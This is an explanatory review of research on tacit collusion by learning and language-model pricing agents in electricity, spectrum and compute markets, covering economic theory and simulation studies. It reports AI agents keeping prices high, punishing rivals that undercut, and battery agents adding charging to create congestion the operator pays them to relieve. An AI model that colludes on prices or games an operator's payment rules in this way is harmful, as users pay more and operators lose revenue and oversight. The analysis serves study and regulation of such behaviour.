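# Tacit collusion among learning agents that allocate bandwidth, compute and energy

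## What is tacit collusion, and who pays when infrastructure agents do it?

Tacit collusion occurs when competitors keep their profits above the competitive level through mutual restraint, without any agreement or communication. Economists developed the theory for firms run by people. Software now sets many of the prices and bids that people once set, and some of it learns from experience which choices are profitable. This matters in power grids, radio bands and computing clusters because many parties depend on the same scarce capacity and have few alternatives. If the programs that trade this capacity learn this kind of restraint, the system's operator or its users will bear the cost.

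In Australia's National Electricity Market, for example, large batteries sell power in the evening alongside gas and hydro plants. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) describes how they bid. A battery's owner sets up to ten prices for each day and states how many megawatts the battery will discharge at each price in every five-minute interval. The owner must fix the prices the day before, but can move megawatts between them until shortly before the interval begins. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand, and the last offer it accepts sets a single public price for everyone. Because this happens 288 times a day, owners typically use an autobidder, software that builds and submits their bids.

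*Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* (2024), a staff paper from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), considers a case in which several sellers each move a few megawatts into a higher price band. Each seller risks only a small part of its output. The operator has to accept a more expensive offer, and the sellers receive the higher price for everything they still sell. Whether this counts as tacit collusion depends on why each seller moved its megawatts.

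### Cartels, market power and useful cooperation

A cartel rests on an agreement, written or spoken. In tacit collusion, according to the OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), each participant chooses its own strategy independently, and the group sustains high profits because its members recognise that they depend on one another. Users can lose just as much either way. But competition law generally prohibits agreements, not high prices, and courts look for some proof of contact between the firms, so tacit collusion mostly falls outside the law. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) remarks that "tacit coordination" would be a better name for legal purposes, since nothing in the economics requires the firms to have communicated.

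Market power is the ability of one participant, acting alone, to move the price in its favour. A battery that holds much of the evening's spare capacity may withhold some of it because the higher price on the rest more than covers the lost sales, even if no rival reacts. A battery engaged in tacit collusion gives up a sale that would have raised its profit today, and the sacrifice is worthwhile only because its rivals hold back too. Both kinds of restraint produce a high price, so an observer cannot tell from the price alone which one is happening.

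Some restraint among competitors is good for users. Telephone companies have to agree on how to connect their networks, or their customers could not call each other, though Ivaldi and colleagues add that companies can also use these agreements to keep prices up. Shared radio spectrum is another example, because every extra user slows the service for everyone else. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (Zai and Berry, 2026) compares total welfare under competition and under collusion. In one version of its model, where only newcomers share a band and compete on price, total welfare can be higher under collusion, because competition drives prices to zero and nothing then discourages crowding.

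### Agents, memory and patience

An agent here is a program that chooses bids, prices or quantities for an owner and adjusts them from experience or by reasoning. Commercial autobidders fit this description loosely, because many of them forecast prices and then compute the best schedule within limits the owner has set, which need not involve learning from the results of past bids. Most simulation studies use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The program tries a price, sees the profit, and revises its estimate of what that price is worth. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another to learn more. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that a real seller sees only the profit from the price it chose, not what other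 prices would have earned.

Much of the current research goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In its simulated market, learning programs set prices against each other and consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating.

Memory is the record of past prices or actions that an agent can use to make its next choice. Its contents vary by study. Zai and Berry's wireless providers remember what every provider did over the last few rounds. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026), a generator's agent remembers its own bids, output and profit, along with the public prices across the network, but it never sees a rival's bid. An agent with no memory cannot respond to what a rival did in the previous round.

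The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much an agent values future reward against present reward. At 0.9, a dollar of profit in the next round is worth 90 cents now. A firm's discount factor follows from the interest rate. At 5% interest a year, it is about 0.9999995 for a five-minute round. A program's discount factor is a setting that somebody chose, so an agent can easily be much less patient than its owner. With five-minute rounds and a factor of 0.95, for example, the agent values profit an hour away at only 54% of profit now.

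### Two sellers, two benchmarks

Measuring how much a group of agents colludes requires knowing what they would earn with no collusion and with as much as possible. A market with two sellers illustrates both. Supplying capacity costs them nothing, each chooses a quantity, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity.

If the rival sells *r*, a seller that sells *q* earns *q*(1 − *q* − *r*). The seller's best response, the action that earns it the most given what the rival does, is to sell *q* = (1 − *r*)/2. Both sellers play a best response only when each sells 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each earns 1/9, or about 0.111. These quantities are the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Most studies of algorithmic collusion use the Nash equilibrium of a single round as their competitive benchmark.

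If the sellers instead maximised their combined profit, they would choose the total *Q* that makes *Q*(1 − *Q*) largest. That total is 1/2, so in this collusive benchmark each sells 1/4 at a price of 1/2 and earns 1/8, or 0.125. The table also includes the case in which the sellers offer everything at cost, the competitive benchmark in some studies of electricity. It also shows users' gain, which is the most they would have paid for the capacity minus what they did pay.

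| Outcome | Each sells | Price | Each seller earns | Users gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers at cost | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Collusive benchmark | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Moving from the Nash equilibrium to the collusive benchmark raises the price by half. The two sellers together gain 0.028, while the users lose 0.097, about three and a half times as much. Most of the users' loss benefits no one, because it is the value of capacity that the sellers could have supplied for free but didn't.

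The collusive outcome is not stable in a single round. If one seller keeps to 1/4, the other does best by selling 3/8, which earns it 0.141. Repetition can make collusion stable. If the betrayed seller goes back to 1/3 for good, the deviator gains 0.016 once and loses 0.014 in every later round, so deviating is unprofitable for any discount factor above 9/17, or about 0.53.

The collusion index places an observed outcome between the two benchmarks:

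collusion index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (collusive profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the collusive benchmark. Calvano and colleagues introduced it, and much of the later literature reports it, but two published scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which covers sellers run by language models, computes the index from prices instead of profits. In the two-seller market, if each seller offers 0.3, the price is 0.4 and each earns 0.12. This outcome scores 0.64 by profit and 0.40 by price. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, apply the index to the firm that earns least, so that one seller's large gain cannot hide another's loss.

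The choice of competitive benchmark matters even more. If the benchmark were offers at cost, the Nash equilibrium itself would score 0.89, although each seller is only pursuing its own immediate profit. A study that uses this benchmark will therefore count ordinary market power as collusion unless it has some further test.

A score above 0 on the usual index may not indicate collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) treats collusion as the only source of profits above the Nash level. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou disagree, and I think the simulations support their view. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) reran the learning method of Calvano and colleagues at different discount factors. The mean index rose from 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 at 0.95, which fits the idea that patience supports collusion.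 But agents with a discount factor of 0.1 give the next round little weight, so the prospect of retaliation can hardly explain their score of 0.20. Some of their profit above the Nash level probably comes from agents that never found their best response.

### Who pays: sellers and buyers

The two sellers above supply capacity, and when agents like these collude, users pay higher prices. Generators, discharging batteries and wireless providers are all sellers of this kind. Eschenbaum estimates that restraint among batteries that share a software provider costs Australian consumers about $5.5 million a year, a modest sum for a national market. However, Energy-Storage.news' *‘One market into many’* (2026) reports the Australian regulator's finding that growth in renewables and storage eased wholesale prices in 2025, though evening prices stayed well above their pre-2022 level.

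Other agents buy capacity, for example by bidding for a share of a radio band or for time on a computing cluster. When they collude, the price falls and the operator loses revenue. Suppose an operator auctions one hour of computing at a time to two agents, each of which values an hour at $10. If they compete, the price climbs towards $10. If they take turns, with one bidding $1 while the other stays out, the operator collects $1 and the winner gains $9. The agents' own customers may benefit for a while, but the operator has less money to expand the system, and the $1 price makes capacity look more plentiful than it is.

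A battery buys power when it charges and sells it when it discharges, and in Australia it submits a separate set of ten price bands for each. Charging less would lower the midday price, and discharging less would raise the evening price.

### Why infrastructure markets are exposed

The features that favour collusion are best documented for electricity. AEMC lists several in the Australian market: the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the power in 2023, a new plant can take more than three years to connect, megawatt-hours are interchangeable, and the operator publishes a lot of data. Some software firms process this data so that a participant can almost see its competitors' planned output for the rest of the day.

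Collusion is easier to sustain with few sellers because each gets a larger share of the collusive profit and gains less by taking the others' customers. Ivaldi and colleagues model *n* identical sellers that compete on price and, once anyone undercuts, price at cost forever. In their model, collusion can last if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

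Frequent repetition makes collusion easier to sustain because retaliation comes sooner. In 2021 the Australian market moved from half-hour to five-minute settlement, which the AEMC counts as a rise from 48 to 288 interactions a day. In the two-seller version of the same model, a sixfold rise in frequency lowers the five-minute discount factor required for collusion from 0.89 to 0.5.

Ivaldi and colleagues show that when demand barely reacts to price, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion does not change, because the gain from undercutting and the loss from retaliation grow in the same proportion. But collusion becomes more profitable, and more harmful to users, who have little choice but to pay.

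Varying demand makes collusion harder to sustain. A seller gains most by undercutting when demand is high, but the retaliation comes later, when demand is on average lower. If demand swings randomly by 50% either side of its average, the discount factor two sellers need to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Predictable swings, such as the daily evening peak in electricity demand, hinder collusion more than random ones because a seller at the peak knows that demand will be lower when retaliation begins.

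Complex constraints also make tacit collusion harder. An agent selling power from a battery has to weigh selling now against selling later, and may have committed some of the battery's capacity to services that keep the grid's frequency steady. When it suddenly sells more, a rival cannot easily tell whether it is undercutting the others or its battery is just full. Differences in cost and capacity also make it harder for sellers to find a division of the market that suits them all. But constraints can also raise prices, because when a transmission line fills up, the few sellers behind it gain market power until the congestion ends. Contracts and price caps limit what sellers can gain from high prices, although AEMC expects the effect of contracts to fade as old ones expire and new ones reflect the higher price.

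The thresholds above are no real obstacle for an owner with a discount factor of 0.9999995, but they matter for programs with short horizons. In the OECD's model, too, collusion can always be sustained, however many firms there are, if everyone sees everything and retaliation is instant. But a market can have many sustainable outcomes, including competitive ones. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory gives little guidance on which one a given industry will reach, and for learning agents the outcome depends on how they learn.

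## How do agents learn to collude without communicating?

Agents that never communicate can reach high prices in two ways. They may learn that undercutting provokes retaliation, which is how economists have long explained tacit collusion among firms. Or they may keep prices high because none has discovered that undercutting would be profitable.

### Why retaliation works

In the two-seller market, permanent retaliation at the Nash quantities deters a deviation if the discount factor, δ, is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The threshold comes from comparing two streams of profit. Holding back is at least as profitable as deviating when

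1/8 ≥ (1 − δ) × 9/64 + δ × 1/9

The left-hand side is a seller's collusive profit per round. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the seller's profit in the round it deviates, 9/64 (about 0.141), and the Nash profits it earns afterward.

Permanent retaliation works poorly for learning agents because they experiment, and a single stray bid would end the collusion forever. Shorter punishments can also work. One round at the Nash quantities is not enough, because it lowers the deviator's profit by 0.014, less than the 0.016 gained by deviating, but two rounds are enough if the discount factor is at least 0.67. The sellers could also punish more harshly by both selling 1/2 for one round, which reduces the price and their profits to zero. This deters deviation at any discount factor of 0.5 or more, as long as the sellers repeat the punishment whenever one of them fails to carry it out.

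### How Q-learning can discover retaliation

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with one row for each state, meaning each situation it can tell apart, and one column for each action. If it remembers the last round's prices, every combination of those prices is a separate state. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total discounted profit from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. After each round the agent updates one entry:

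new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, and *s*′ is its new state. Max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest estimate in the new state's row, so it represents what the agent expects to earn later. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one round's experience shifts the old estimate.

An agent with memory can learn about retaliation through the max term. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the rival answers any deviation with two rounds at the Nash quantity. Restraint yields 0.125 a round forever, a discounted total of 1.25. The state just after a deviation is worth only 1.224, because the next two rounds have lower payoffs. Deviating yields 0.141 immediately, so its total value is 0.141 + 0.9 × 1.224 = 1.242, slightly less than restraint. An agent without memory has no separate row for the rounds after a deviation,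 so it adds the same future value to every action. Deviating then looks better than restraint, at 0.141 + 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.266.

An agent must try an action to learn how well it works. Agents usually experiment by picking a random action with some probability, called the exploration rate, which in many studies shrinks towards zero over time. Each agent's experiments change the conditions its rivals are learning about. Q-learning reliably finds the best strategy for a single agent in a stable environment, but it is not guaranteed to do so when several agents learn at once.

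### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learners would learn to retaliate anyway. Two agents sold similar products and chose among 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. Each agent remembered both prices from the previous round, which gave it 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, stopping a session once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

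The agents captured between 70% and 90% of the gap between Nash profit and monopoly profit, and 85% in the setting studied most closely. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one agent to undercut for a single round while the other followed its learned strategy. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The deviation lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. The researchers took this as a sign of punishment, since prices that were merely drifting back to their resting point would not fall further first.

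Prices also fell in the cases where they should in theory. At a discount factor of 0.35, the agents captured only 16% of the gap, and the coarse list of prices alone could account for 12%. Agents without memory did little better than that.

These agents learned slowly. In the middle of the range of settings, a session took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be about eight years in a market with 288 rounds a day. The owner of a battery would therefore have to train such an agent against simulated rivals rather than on live bids, and hope that the strategy worked against real ones.

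### High prices without threats

Agents with no memory cannot retaliate, but they can still end up colluding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied two memoryless Q-learners in a game where each player has $2 and either keeps it or puts it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If *g* is 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. When only one invests, the investor ends up with $1.80 and the other player with $3.80. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but the agents invested most of the time.

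The agents return to investing together because their estimates of what each action pays go out of date at different speeds. While both invest, each learns that investing pays well. One agent occasionally experiments, finds that keeping the money pays even better, and switches. The other soon follows. Both then earn $2, and because they keep their money in almost every round, their estimate for keeping it drops quickly. They rarely try investing, so their estimate for investing still reflects the period when both did it. Investing looks better again, and both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

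More frequent exploration keeps the agents' estimates up to date. In a continuous-time version of the game in which both agents start with the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that cooperation dies out if the exploration rate is at least 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*). This threshold rises with the gain from joint restraint, from 18% when *g* is 1.2 to 67% when *g* is 1.8, and few owners would let an agent bid at random that often.

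In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) also trace seemingly collusive profits to insufficient exploration, and find that Q-learners compete once they explore thoroughly. Abada and Lambin (2020) reached a similar conclusion about simulated battery operators.

In the most extreme case, the agents never try undercutting. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, consider Q-learners whose value estimates all start at zero. If every agent happens to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, the estimate for that price becomes positive while the estimate for undercutting stays at zero. Once exploration ends, the agents charge the high price forever. Chica and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability, though the sequence of choices used in the proof becomes very unlikely when exploration is long. The same argument works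 for the competitive price, so chance can determine which price the agents end up charging.

Some agents learn to collude without modelling their rivals. A bandit learner, for example, tracks only a running estimate of the profit from each action. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied when two such learners would settle on high prices. If the two are identical and deterministic, they choose the same price in every round. They therefore record profits when both charge the high price and when both charge the low one, but never the profit from undercutting. Both settle on the high price because it earns more in the rounds they record.

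Douglas and colleagues prove that identical deterministic learners always end up colluding. A pair that keeps randomising never does in the long run, and a pair whose randomness fades over time sometimes does. Whether a pair colludes depends on how often the two agents happen to choose the same action at the same time. Small differences between them, such as different ways of breaking ties, may not prevent collusion.

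The best-known deterministic rule is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which favours actions that have earned high rewards or that the agent has seldom tried. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers: Algorithmic Collusion*, found that learners running price experiments could reach the monopoly price when profits had little noise, but settled at the Nash price when profits were noisy. This is mildly reassuring for power grids, where profits vary with weather and demand.

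Most other standard learning rules seem to compete, at least in simple markets. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven learning rules in a market where the cheapest seller wins all the demand. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended close to the competitive price. When UCB played against itself, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling.

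### How the agents' information changes the outcome

An agent's observations can determine whether it can learn the competitive outcome at all. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, analyses sellers that choose quantities, as in the two-seller market, except that chance also affects the price. Each agent follows a rule for choosing a quantity based on what it observes, and gradually adjusts that rule towards the choices it estimates to be more profitable.

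Agents that observe only the last round's price can learn the Nash equilibrium if each seller's best response is not too sensitive to its rival's quantity. Textbook versions of this market meet that condition.

Possnig then constructs a richer signal with two possible values, where the effect of today's quantities on the next value depends on the current one. Agents that base their choices on this signal never settle at the Nash equilibrium, even in markets where agents that saw only the last price could have learned it. With positive probability, they learn a collusive strategy in which they sell little when the signal has one value and sell a lot, as punishment, when it has the other. In one simulation, agents that started close to the Nash equilibrium moved away from it towards collusion.

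An operator that publishes more data might therefore make competition harder for agents to learn. However, Possnig designed this signal to have that effect, so the result does not show that the data grid operators actually publish would do the same.

### Agents built on language models

A language model can reason about prices from the first round, so it needs no training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and notes it had written to itself.

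Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the Nash level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected their profits. Agents whose instructions repeated that profit was important earned close to the monopoly profit, while agents reminded that lower prices increase sales earned less.

The agents' notes sometimes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset sessions to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with one of them. The agent then charged substantially more. The researchers also report high prices with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

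However, an agent that mentions price wars may not retaliate when a rival cuts its price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Of nine language-model pricing agents that had received instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the full cut, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have lowered its price by only about 37% as much. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the Nash level. The open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

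These results are compatible with those of Fish and colleagues, because an agent may keep its price high for fear of retaliation even if its rival would never retaliate. The two studies agree less on how often GPT-5.2 reaches high prices. Tran and Yu ran shorter sessions, and in two of them prices were still falling at round 100.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, in five markets of the same kind. Three reached collusive prices by round 23, which is less than two hours if rounds last five minutes. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level, where charging more reduces sellers' profits. New agents opened near the price ceiling in their instructions, so some of the high prices may simply reflect agents using that ceiling as a reference point.

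How the owner sets up the agent matters as much as the choice of model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that language models sustained high prices when they saw the full price history, including rivals' prices, and chose a new price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models saw only summaries of their own profits and set a pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds.

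*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of patient agents sustained high prices and that differences between agents generally weakened collusion. Differences in model size were an exception because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. A simple instruction not to collude pushed prices below the Nash level, almost to cost.

### Is it collusion if nobody retaliates?

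Many economists would not call it collusion when agents have merely failed to discover undercutting. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes genuine collusion, which is sustained by rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, in which agents miss a profitable chance to undercut. According to the 2020 study, the difference matters in practice because firms would soon abandon a program that optimised badly, so its high prices would not last.

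But in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) question whether even the founding experiment showed genuine collusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and confirmed that undercutting for one round usually loses money, as it did in 92% of pairs. They then fixed each agent's strategy and calculated the most profitable sequence of prices its rival could choose in response. That sequence raised the rival's profit by 17.5% on average.

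The apparent punishment was also indiscriminate, because an agent cut its price whether a rival had undercut it or raised prices. When the researchers matched agents with a rival that would cooperate until someone undercut it and then compete forever, 77% undercut it within four rounds, although an agent that had learned to respect threats should have held back.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Calvano and colleagues that about half of their main sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, with an average loss from imperfect play of 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier check covered only single departures from the usual prices, after which the agent returned to its old strategy. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%, which is still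 far from zero, though the sample is very small. Most plausibly, Q-learners learn a reaction that defeats a simple undercut but would not deter a competent planner.

*Less than meets the eye* (2024) goes further and argues that the reaction plays no part in keeping prices high. It attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishment to simultaneous experiments and slow learning.

High prices alone don't show whether agents have learned to punish a rival that undercuts them. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small language model against different scripted rivals. One version learned to keep its price high because its training rival copied every cut. Another learned to match the cuts of a rival that cheated. When each version played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned about one and a half times the Nash profit. A 10% price cut was profitable in the first pair, because neither agent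 responded to cuts, but it lost money in the second. This kind of enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs.

The objection is fair as a point about definitions, since an agent that has never tried undercutting is not holding back for fear of the consequences. But users pay the same high price either way. Owners might also keep such agents, because an owner who sees profits above the competitive level has little reason to suspect a problem. However, these high prices are more vulnerable to a capable newcomer, which could profit from undercutting without facing an effective response.

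The distinction matters most when an operator or regulator chooses a remedy. Hiding rivals' bids, or publishing them late, makes retaliation harder, but it would do nothing about the bandit learners that Douglas and colleagues studied, which collude without seeing any rival's price. Those agents need better information about the choices they did not make, which an operator that clears the market could supply by calculating what other bids would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that enough feedback of this kind removes spontaneous coupling. The feedback would not break up a group of agents that have already learned that undercutting raises their profit now but reduces it by more later.

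Separating agents that trained together could also help for a time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired their agents with ones they had not trained with and stopped the learning, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In the original experiment, where rematched agents kept learning, profits fell sharply and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. In a market with five-minute rounds, every 10,000 rounds would take about five weeks. Replacing a language-model agent may not help even temporarily, since the new agents in *Sticky Collusion* set their first prices above the monopoly level and pushed prices up.

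## Do learned bidders collude in simulated electricity markets?

Learning agents in simulated power markets usually end up bidding above cost. In one small network, some of them also punished a rival that competed too hard, as colluding sellers would. Elsewhere the high prices have simpler explanations, because grid limits can let a single generator raise the price without help from its rivals.

### How a power market clears

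Generators in a power market submit offers, and the operator decides how much each one produces. This decision, called the dispatch, meets demand at the lowest total cost without overloading any transmission line. The price at each location is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. If no line is full, that cost is the same across the grid, so there is only one price.

Suppose a city needs 100 MW. Generators in the north offer plenty of power at €20 per megawatt-hour, and a single generator in the city offers 100 MW at €40. If the line between them can carry 100 MW, the north supplies everything and the price is €20 in both places. If the line can carry only 60 MW, the operator has to take the other 40 MW from the city generator, and the price is €40 in the city and €20 in the north.

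The city generator can now raise its offer to €400 and still sell its 40 MW. Users in the city pay €400 for all their power, although no rival has withheld any capacity.

### Four generators on a small network

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tried to distinguish this kind of market power from collusion in a simulated market with four generators and seven locations (buses). They adapted the network from a 2022 study by Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan, who chose it because strongly collusive outcomes are possible there. Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan counted an outcome as collusive if every generator earned more than it would in any Nash equilibrium. This standard is strict, but applying it requires finding every equilibrium, which is practical only in very simple markets. The standard also doesn't show why profits are high.

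The four generators could produce 157 MW in total. Demand was 66, 85 or 96 MW, so any three of them could have met it if the lines had no limits. Costs were €20 per megawatt-hour for every generator, or ranged from €10 to €30, or from €1 to €40. The three demand levels, three sets of costs and two versions of the network, with and without line limits, gave 18 market environments. Demand and costs stayed fixed within each environment, so any change in prices came from the agents.

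Each agent chose only the slope of its offer curve. At a slope of zero, it offered all its power at cost. A steeper slope raised the price of each successive block of output, within a limit chosen to match the market's price cap of €4,000. The agents learned with TD3, a method in which one neural network chooses the bid and others estimate the resulting profit. During training, those estimates could use information about all the generators, but each agent later bid on its own. Every market cleared 100,000 times, or almost a year of five-minute intervals.

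The researchers measured markups against a market in which every generator bids at cost. Without line limits, markups were generally modest and followed no clear pattern. With line limits, they were much larger, and they grew as demand rose and as the generators' costs became more alike. This fits both explanations, because similar costs make collusion easier and high demand on a congested network makes individual generators harder to replace.

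Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then ran closer tests on three of the nine markets with line limits. They chose markets where prices were fairly stable, the agents were not just bidding the maximum, and a generator could have raised its immediate profit by changing only its own bid. Because they were looking for the most suspicious cases, the share that passed does not estimate how often learned bidders collude.

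### Three tests for collusion

To test for punishment, the researchers forced one trained generator to compete. In each round, a solver chose the bid that would maximize that generator's immediate profit if the others repeated their latest bids. If the threat of punishment were keeping prices high, the others should bid lower for a while, cutting that generator's profit, and then return to their old bids.

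In the market with low demand and the widest cost differences, all three rivals did this. With low demand and moderate cost differences, two of them reacted strongly and the third hardly reacted. The researchers suggest that the third was free-riding, since the other two could cut the deviator's profit without its help. In the remaining market, with medium demand and the widest cost differences, no clear punishment followed and the deviator kept its gain.

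The researchers also retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profit. If threats were keeping prices high, bids should then have fallen towards cost. Bids did not reliably fall, and the size and direction of the change varied between agents and markets. But when the researchers forced a deviation again, the punishment no longer appeared in either low-demand market.

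Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as support for collusion in the low-demand markets, because the punishment depended on memory and foresight. That seems generous, since removing the agents' memory was almost bound to end the punishment. It is more telling that bids stayed high without memory. The researchers accept that market power created by the network partly explains the high bids. Some of the short-sighted agents may also have failed to find their best bids, as memoryless Q-learners sometimes do.

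The last test restarted competition from the learned bids. The generators repeatedly took turns switching to whichever bid was immediately most profitable, which tends to lead towards a Nash equilibrium. If the learned bids were collusive, the generators that moved first should gain initially but end up worse off than under the learned bids.

In the two-seller market, for example, both sellers start at the collusive quantity of 1/4 and each earns 0.125. One then raises its quantity to 3/8 and earns 0.141. The other's best response is to sell 5/16, which cuts the first seller's profit to 0.117. As they keep adjusting, both approach the Nash profit of 0.111.

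Both low-demand markets followed this pattern, most clearly with moderate cost differences, where every generator's profit fell below its learned level. The medium-demand market did not. However, this test shows only that the learned bids earned more than renewed competition would, so agents that had never discovered a better bid would also pass it. It cannot show that the agents held back because they foresaw the consequences.

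The main evidence for collusion is therefore the punishment. It reasonably suggests that threats played some part in raising prices in the two low-demand markets, alongside market power that would have raised them anyway. But the forced deviator looked only one round ahead. A rival that planned further might have profited despite the punishment, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found with Q-learners.

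Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices in the medium-demand market to market power. This is probably most of the explanation, but a generator fully exploiting its market power would already have been making its most profitable bid. The generator in this test made more profit when the solver changed its bid, so incomplete learning probably contributed too.

### Sixty-six generators in a British test system

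Results from a much larger simulation suggest market power. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) modelled the British transmission grid with 29 locations and 66 generators, using a year of real demand data. In its day-ahead market, which schedules production for every hour of the following day, each agent bid between one and two times its cost. The agents pursued only their own profit and learned by PPO or SAC, two methods that gradually adjust a neural network towards more profitable bids. The researchers ran each method both with a separate network for each agent and with a single shared network.

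All four types of learner ended with average bids near 1.5 times cost. On 36 days held out of training, the two PPO versions produced average prices 1.50 and 1.56 times what they would have been with bids at cost. Users paid these higher prices even though the cost of producing the power changed by less than 1%.

Pan and colleagues then changed the learned bids by hand. When they changed one generator's bid at a time, profit never rose above the level it had already reached, and it was highest when that generator bid about 1.5 to 1.7 times cost. When all 66 generators bid the same multiple of cost, total profit kept rising as the multiple increased to its limit of 2.

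This looks like market power because each generator was bidding about as high as it profitably could on its own, without giving up immediate profit. They could have earned much more by all raising their bids together, but they never learned to.

The joint gain was hard to discover because each agent learned only from the effect of its own bid on its own profit. For example, the model's 14 nuclear generators are among its 16 cheapest. Demand almost always exceeds what those 16 can supply, so a more expensive generator sets the price. A nuclear generator that raises its bid alone hardly affects the price, although it would benefit greatly if everyone bid higher. The agents experimented with bids close to 1.5, so they were very unlikely to all try much higher bids at once.

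The figure of 1.5 should be treated with some caution, because it is the middle of the permitted range and untrained agents start near it. Learning did have some effect. One type of learner tried bids averaging about 1.7 times cost before returning to 1.5. In two other test grids, the generators that set the price learned to bid closer to cost, because a generator that kept its bid high while others lowered theirs lost output to them. Prices ended 7% to 10% above the level that bidding at cost would produce in a grid with 73 generators, and 23% to 29% above it in a model of the Australian market. Pan and colleagues also warn against treating the learned bids as equilibrium strategies.

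Competition was stronger in the simulated British real-time market, which adjusts the day-ahead schedule every half hour. The agents could again bid up to twice their cost, but an agent that raised its bid on its own rarely profited from it. Average bids fell to 1.04 times cost with one type of learner and to between 1.24 and 1.40 times cost with the others.

The agents also missed a large joint gain in the market for reserves, where the operator pays generators to keep capacity available. No generator could add more than £0.08 million a day to its profit by raising its reserve bid alone. If all of them had raised their reserve bids to £150 per megawatt-hour, together they would have gained £9.05 million a day. With the bids they learned, the agents earned only £0.56 million to £3.69 million a day more than they would have by bidding at cost.

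Agents can also exploit an operator without keeping prices high. Pan and colleagues simulated a local market in which the operator pays companies that run batteries to relieve overloaded lines. The agents kept their offers close to the lowest permitted price, but they created demand for their own service by planning extra charging that made the lines more congested. With 24 SAC agents, the operator had to buy relief in 18.7% of periods, up from 5.0%. Most of the effect disappeared when the operator excluded this extra charging from its calculation of how much relief it needed.

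### Batteries and charging hubs

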